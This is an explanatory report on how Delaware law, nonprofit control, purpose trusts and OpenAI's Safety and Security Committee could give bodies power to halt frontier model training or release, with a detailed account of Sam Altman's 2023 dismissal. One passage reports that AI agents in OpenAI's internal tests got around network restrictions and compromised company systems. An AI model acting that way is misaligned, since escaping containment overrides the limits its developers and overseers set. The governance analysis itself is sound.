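# Corporate boards, benefit trusts and safety committees as authorities over building frontier AI models

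## Who could refuse to let a frontier model be built

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company produces a model, or trains it further, through a computation called a training run, and then usually releases it to customers or the public. Someone at the company decides to go ahead with the training run and with the release. The law and the company's founding documents determine whether anyone else could overrule those decisions.

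### Three places for the decision

A government could refuse through state licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs permission to sell a drug. The United States has moved towards this without enacting it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these centre on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks (a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* described a world in which no institution had the power to make a frontier laboratory delay or withdraw a model. That description soon became outdated. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three bills in Congress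 that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, and they think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Under management discretion, the chief executive and staff decide what the company builds and releases. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, under which the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model. If they chose to deploy it, they shared the decision with the board before doing so.

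Some founders wanted a third arrangement, a body within the company's legal structure but outside its management, with members who would not profit from approving a model. Such a body holds a private veto if it can forbid a model's training or release.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and hoped to become an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added a concern that the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Investors would probably not welcome this, so someone else needs the authority to keep the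 promise.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public, which has no contract with it, cannot. Anthropic argued that the larger the externalities, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public, and that AI's might be larger than any before. This argument supports regulation at least as well as it supports a trust, since governments deal with most pollution by law. Anthropic's case for a private body was that the technology was advancing faster than the laws and norms that restrain other hazardous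 industries.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman give the same reason in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and they were well placed to know it as the company's outside counsel on the design. They add that the founders did not start a charity because they believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, which meant raising money from people who expected a return.

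### How a company reaches a decision

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law, stockholders elect the directors. The directors, acting as a board, appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the staff and runs the work.

Stockholders have only indirect power over whether a model is built. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and in most companies the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause. But stockholders have no right to manage the business themselves, as Open Casebook explains. An investor who thought a planned model too dangerous could vote against the directors or sell the shares, but could not order the engineers to stop.

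Courts also mostly leave board decisions alone. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, treats the business judgment rule as the centrepiece of Delaware corporate law. Under this rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The rule covers cancelling a training run as well as starting one. In an ordinary company, though, directors must still look for the lawful course that serves stockholders best, and cancelling a model is easier to defend on those terms if the model would have lost money.

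Two provisions in the Delaware Code let founders alter this chain. The first says the board directs the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation), so a charter can give some of the board's powers to other people. On the face of it, founders could use the charter to require an outside body's approval for every training run. The second lets the charter give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A holder with almost no financial claim on the company can therefore choose most of its board.

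The clothing company Patagonia, which has a similar structure, illustrates that who picks the trustees matters as much as what the trustees can do. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) describes a trust that received 2% of the stock, with all the votes, and an environmental organisation that received the other 98%, with no votes but the right to dividends. The trust elects the board. The founding family guides the trust, and Fortune (2022) observed that the family had given away the profits but kept control.

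When a nonprofit or a trust elects an AI company's directors, they must satisfy it to keep their seats, but the rest of the chain of authority stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. Those directors still sit as a board, owe the duties Delaware law imposes on directors, and work through a chief executive.

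### The legal forms

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for the company, purpose or people they serve rather than for themselves. For directors it has two parts, loyalty and care. A director who learns in a board meeting that the company plans to buy a warehouse, and buys it first to resell at a profit, breaks the duty of loyalty. A director who votes for the purchase without reading anything about it may break the duty of care, although Delaware courts intervene only when the negligence is gross.

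A nonprofit serves a stated purpose instead of stockholders. A nonprofit hospital can charge for operations and end the year with a surplus, but the surplus goes back into the hospital. A nonprofit can also control an ordinary business, as OpenAI's does. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and not to advance "the private gain of any person". Attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, enforce such purposes on the public's behalf.

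A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. A paint maker whose stated purpose is clean rivers could buy a safer, more expensive pigment without having to claim that the choice would raise profits. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs.

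Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, but no court there ruled on PBC directors' duties until July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC short of capital raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, and it dismissed the claims. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director's balancing decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This generous standard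 gives much the same protection to a board that presses on with a model as to one that holds it back for the public's sake. Anthropic made a related point when explaining why it also wanted a trust. It said the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public.

In a trust, trustees hold property for the good of somebody else, such as a child. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead and has no named beneficiary. Delaware's statute recognises purpose trusts even when the purpose is not charitable, which traditional common law did not. The law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) lists popular uses, including keeping a collection of cars or manuscripts together, maintaining a cryogenically preserved person or animal and, increasingly, looking after a business. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiary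 to take careless trustees to court, somebody else has to do it. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, named that person the "enforcer". The Anthropic trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose matches the company's.

A board committee is one or more directors who do part of the board's work. In the PBC case, one of the two investors had two designees on the board, so the board formed a special committee of independent directors to negotiate the financing. A Delaware committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers if the board or the bylaws confer them, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that need a stockholder vote. A board can ordinarily take back the powers it has conferred, unless another agreement prevents it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, not of the board that runs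 the business.

### Four powers, and two things to stop

These forms can carry four different powers that are easy to confuse. Electing directors is the most indirect. A trust that objects to a model has to find directors who share the objection, and those directors then have to win a vote and instruct the chief executive. By then the training run may be over. The board can act more quickly by dismissing the chief executive, but the successor may go on to train the same model.

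A power to forbid a release applies directly to the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power under a memorandum with California's attorney general, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that it covers even models that meet the company's own safety thresholds. Advice binds nobody, and Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, do not count a right to warn, audit or recommend as control. That may be a little too strict when the adviser also has some other power over the people being advised. Anthropic says its trust both chooses directors and advises the board and leadership, and directors are likely to listen closely to someone who decides whether they stay. The OpenAI Foundation also combines powers. *Not For Private Gain* lists the foundation's power to halt a release separately from its right to appoint and remove the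 directors of the business.

Authority to block a model's release does not include authority to stop its training. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and they would have an outside supervisor's authority separately cover the start of a large training run. An unreleased model can do work inside the company, including work on its successor, and it can do damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's finding that, between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. A veto confined to releases does not cover training or internal testing, so the exact wording of a body's powers matters. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes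 the remit of OpenAI's committee as covering safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the stopping power that the group names is over release.

The gap runs the other way too. An order to stop training does nothing about models already in customers' hands.

### Five conditions for a refusal that holds

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over AI requires authority, information, independence and time, and they distrust any power to stop it that nobody has used or tested. These requirements imply that a body attached to a company will struggle to make a stop last unless it meets five conditions: it has legal authority, it gets information in time, it is willing to act, staff carry out its order, and it survives afterwards.

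Legal authority means a charter, contract or statute lets a body forbid training, release or both. Timely information means the body learns of a danger while a refusal can still change the outcome. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A committee that relied on those engineers for information would have understood it no earlier than they did.

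Willingness to refuse is harder to judge from a document. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. It used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. People whose pay or shares depend on a model going ahead have a reason to find the evidence against it inconclusive. The prospect of a fight with colleagues can also make people less willing to refuse, and rules about shareholdings don't remove it.

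Directors and trustees do not operate the data centres, so other people have to carry out their order to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, whether anyone can halt a system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people can decide that it should halt. A board's order needs both, as well as engineers who will follow it even when their chief executive would prefer that they did not. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. A company that wanted its staff to obey an unpopular order to stop would have to offer them similar protection.

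Survival means that the body keeps its members and powers after it refuses. If the people it refused can replace its members, they can do so and ask again. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test any supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor, and the same test applies to a board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving.

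## The power to dismiss the chief executive, tested at OpenAI in November 2023

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman ran OpenAI's nonprofit, a charity. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money for computing. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The company kept this structure until it reorganised in 2025.

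Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman. KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics* records that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose and lost. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and one of Musk's paid experts, told the jury that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At OpenAI, the power to dismiss the chief executive was the directors' main means of influencing what the company built.

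The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal. They made up only half of the board, so they needed an employee's vote to be sure of a majority, and Sutskever voted with them. His stake in the company was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, so he had far more to lose than they did.

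Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion over five years, and its customers relied on services that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's employees risked losing their jobs, and many also held shares. A collapse would have ended a sale the company was arranging that autumn, in which employees could sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

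### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and many of the private messages that followed.

On Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman, who was in a Las Vegas hotel, asked how he could help. In its public statement the board gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no example. It expected "a seamless transition". The board also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay on as an employee. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's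 chief executive, had received no warning. At the trial he called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Over the weekend the directors lost the support of most of the company's senior staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors half an hour to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit. According to Fortune's timeline (2023), Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, tried to rehire Altman.

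The directors also looked for a solution that did not involve Altman. Sutskever later testified under oath that OpenAI had discussed a merger with Anthropic, and that Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about it, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was already a competitor. The two companies did not merge.

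By Sunday evening the talks about Altman's return had broken down. The board stood by its decision and said his "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between early that evening and Monday morning. When he asked her how things were going, she answered "directionally very bad", and she hoped that Nadella could help undo the decision.

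On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Nadella also offered to hire every OpenAI employee. In a letter to the board, staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought the two men back, as Meyer (2023) reported the same day in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*. Field counts more than 750 signatures. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part.

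On Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread in which Altman discussed names with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Altman eventually proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Altman would be chief executive without a seat on the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers too risky. Altman wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it.

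The directors agreed to take Altman back, and OpenAI completed the change on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever's future at the company was still under discussion. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

### The reasons for the dismissal

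The directors' case relied heavily on a 52-page memo by Sutskever. At the trial he said the directors had asked him for it and he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what the memo called a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least that long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo only to the three independent directors because, he said in his October 2025 deposition, they were the people he was having the discussions with (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Some of the material, including screenshots, came from Murati.

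Toner told the court that no single act had led to the vote. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year before the vote, from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reported that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board hearing little. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that dishonesty was spreading because others at the company copied him. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that the nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure, but the structure needed executives who kept the board informed.

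In her evidence, Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, undermining her and setting executives against each other. She said her complaints were "completely management related". Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for dismissing him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she feared the company would collapse.

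Altman denied the charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied or misled them, he replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. Some of these witnesses may have had grudges, and Murati now runs a competing company. But self-interest does not explain Sutskever's testimony well, because he had billions of dollars in OpenAI and helped to bring Altman back.

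The new board's inquiry reached a milder conclusion. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it has no duty to. OpenAI did not release the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the memo or the directors' examples. In a response quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam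 Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

WilmerHale found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Shear had said much the same on 20 November 2023, when he was working for the directors who had fired Altman, so the claim does not rest only on WilmerHale, whose clients had just joined a board that Altman helped to choose. Shear wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling the company's models. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a more personal explanation in an email to colleagues that Sunday. He wrote that, as best he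 understood, Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email.

The staff rebelled against the dismissal of a chief executive whom most of them wanted to keep, and they had heard little about the reasons for it. The directors were not trying to prevent a model from being built, and nobody ordered an engineer to stop work. The events of November 2023 are therefore poor evidence of how staff would react to an order to halt a particular model. They might accept the order, especially if the board showed them test results that frightened them, or they might find the results unconvincing and rebel anyway.

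### What the board heard about safety approvals

Safety came into the dispute indirectly, through what Altman had told people about approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who depended on executives to tell them what the safety board had decided.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to his dismissal.

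Murati described a similar incident, testifying that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he was telling the truth. She checked with the general counsel and put the model through the panel anyway, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, with no safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, her account contradicts that allegation, though by her account Altman still made a false statement about a safety procedure. Asked to assume that the lawyer's version was true, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out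 to be safe.

Altman's general denial covers these incidents, but OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not mention the panel. The approvals can still be reconciled with the review's conclusion. A director who hears that a panel approved three changes, and then discovers that it approved only one, may stop believing the chief executive without thinking any of the changes dangerous. WilmerHale would reasonably call that a loss of trust. It is still a serious matter for a body meant to oversee safety, because the directors did not know about the India test while it was going on and so could not have objected to it.

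### How much power the board had

One reading is that the directors never had real power over Altman. They could formally dismiss him, but employees and an investor made them reverse the decision within five days. Altman rejected at least one compromise during that time. On Sunday he told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a configuration, and that he and Nadella had replied that it didn't work. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board at the end of the month.

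Legally, though, the decision held. Altman stopped being chief executive on Friday, and the directors appointed two successors in three days, the second despite protests from almost all the staff. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote the directors out. Nadella testified that the directors could have ignored his suggestions about the new board, and legally he was right. Murati told Altman that weekend that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Even Altman was unsure how it would end, and offered in a text to "just walk away" if that would help.

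If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with few people left in it, while their former researchers built models at Microsoft. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter that nearly all one's colleagues are signing is easier than changing employers, and the board gave way before the signatories had to do so. But Murati and Nadella both feared mass departures, and Microsoft's offer meant that staff could leave without giving up their work. Murati still said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. She was defending her own conduct, but the directors, who had strong reasons to doubt such warnings, evidently came to take them seriously.

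Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they hurried, gave important people no notice, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Their public statement is difficult to defend, because it accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving an example, which left staff and reporters to guess at the reasons. The directors still gave no examples when the company's own executives demanded reasons.

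The directors also badly misjudged Murati. She had given Sutskever some of his evidence, and he testified that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so the directors may well have taken her support for granted. According to Toner, however, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she would not tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner has an interest in spreading the blame. Even so, before dismissing a chief executive, a board needs to know whether the successor will defend the decision, and OpenAI's board did not.

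The directors had some good reasons for secrecy. They suspected Altman of misleading them, and a long inquiry would have given him time to organise. If the reports McCauley heard were accurate, he and Brockman began calling staff within hours. Giving public examples of his conduct might also have exposed Murati and others who still worked at OpenAI.

A better explanation would also probably not have saved the decision, because the two best-informed executives changed sides anyway. Murati testified that she had asked for a fuller justification, but her texts from that weekend suggest that she had received one. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", yet she kept trying to reverse the decision. Sutskever had written the 52 pages himself, but he signed the letter because, he said, he did not want the company destroyed. Ordinary employees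 knew much less, and examples might have persuaded some of them, though they would have had to weigh those examples against the same fear of collapse and against the share sale.

The directors' mistakes explain part of the reversal, mainly its speed. The dismissal would have had a better chance of lasting if they had moved more slowly, presented evidence and secured a committed successor. It would still have depended on hundreds of employees choosing to stay at OpenAI when Sam Altman could take them to Microsoft.

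A more favourable reading is that the board lost the main argument but won some concessions. Altman came back without a seat on the board and had to accept a director who had voted against him. Brockman lost the chair and his seat, and the list of the nonprofit's board that GeekWire published during the 2026 trial did not include him. The company went through an outside investigation, which an ordinary chief executive who had just beaten his board would probably have avoided. Afterwards it adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and added board committees, including one for the mission. If the directors had resigned on Monday, as the staff demanded, they might have got none of this.

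Most of these gains were small or temporary. Altman was a director again by March 2024, less than four months after his dismissal. The inquiry reported to a board chosen in negotiations with him, and that board unanimously declared him and Brockman the right leaders. At the same time it elected three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts. The nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but most of the directors willing to use it had left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested came from the safety field, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the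 problem.

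## The power to halt a release at OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. As a member, Altman would help write the board's advice on his own plans. The committee had 90 days to produce recommendations, which the full board could accept or ignore. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had dismantled the company's AI safety team only weeks earlier, and that Sutskever and other leading safety staff had just left.

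The committee became more independent over the next few months. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models, joined while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI. In September 2024 Kolter became chair and Altman left the committee. That month the board signed a written consent defining the committee's powers. The committee's current powers still come from that document, which OpenAI has not published.

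### How the nonprofit kept the committee

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority stockholder.

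The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own. After they pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. On 27 October it signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on nearly identical terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

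Before the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, managed the whole business through its board and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI when it arrived, and had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. The restructuring ended all of these arrangements. The Foundation received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors and a veto over safety and security decisions.

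California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". But Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

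### From the Foundation's shares to a halted release

The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group PBC starts with its Class N common stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other stockholders. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain points out, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum applies the word "sole" only to appointments, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the nonprofit's alone.

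Stockholders could not choose the replacements, but they could remove directors they thought cared too much about safety, and the remaining directors might become more careful not to displease them. Such a vote would be hard to win. If the Foundation's 26% counts towards the total, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give the stock up.

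The PBC's directors balance the usual three interests on most questions, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. The memorandum expressly excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, using the Delaware provision that lets founders depart from the usual rules for boards. A director who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore vote to hold it back without weighing what the delay will cost investors.

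A director who follows this duty could still favour releasing the model if they sincerely believed that humanity would lose more from waiting for a medical discovery, or from a careless competitor taking the lead, than from the release. The duty excludes stockholders' financial interests from that decision but does not determine the outcome.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, a separate corporation, so its votes do not automatically bind the PBC. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign an agreement giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". They must send the agreement to California's attorney general, along with any material amendments, but they do not have to publish it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had disclosed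 nothing about this right by September 2026, including whether it was still in place.

The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one whose risks fall below the thresholds that would normally block it. Those thresholds come from the company's own safety framework. The power to override them means the committee can disagree with the company about which capabilities are dangerous and decide that a threshold is too lenient.

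Suppose a new model tests just below OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons, and staff recommend releasing it. The committee could still block the release, and the PBC's directors could not cite lost revenue as a reason to go ahead. If they released the model anyway, they would presumably breach the contract, and the Foundation could replace them.

The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they are told about the safety of AI. This is an improvement on 2023, when OpenAI's directors had no such guarantee and received late or inaccurate information about some safety approvals. But if executives keep a failed test from the PBC's directors, this clause gives the chair no right to hear of it.

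### What the words leave open about training

The committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development must include training. But neither the California memorandum nor the Delaware announcement expressly empowers the committee to halt anything except a release.

On a generous reading, the committee could also stop a training run. It has an approval right over actions relating to safety and security, and training a model that might escape its test environment is clearly such an action. A pause in training is also plainly a measure that reduces risk. The drafters may have mentioned releases only to remove any doubt about them.

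On a stricter reading, the committee could not cancel a training run. "Up to and including" usually introduces the most severe item on a scale, as in "penalties up to and including dismissal", so halting a release would be the most the committee could do. The reference to "current practice" also limits the approval right to what the committee was doing before October 2025, and the only publicly known practice is reviewing models before release.

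The generous reading, that the approval right covers development as well as releases, fits the text somewhat better. If the right covered only releases, it would add little to the power to halt them, and the text would have no reason to mention development. A committee trying to stop an expensive training run would still want clearer wording. The September 2024 consent and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC may contain clearer wording, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant parts of both.

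The meaning of "release" could also be disputed. OpenAI's staff can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. The committee could argue that internal use is a form of deployment and so falls within its oversight, but its express power to halt a release would not obviously apply.

OpenAI has also not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The committee may have some control over what counts as one, because the rule that directors must consider only the mission extends to "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. They can therefore probably bring a question under the rule by taking it up.

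The Foundation could also try to stop a training run by appointing PBC directors who would order a halt. That would take time, and there is no public example of the Foundation doing so. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 but presented the pause as the company's own decision.

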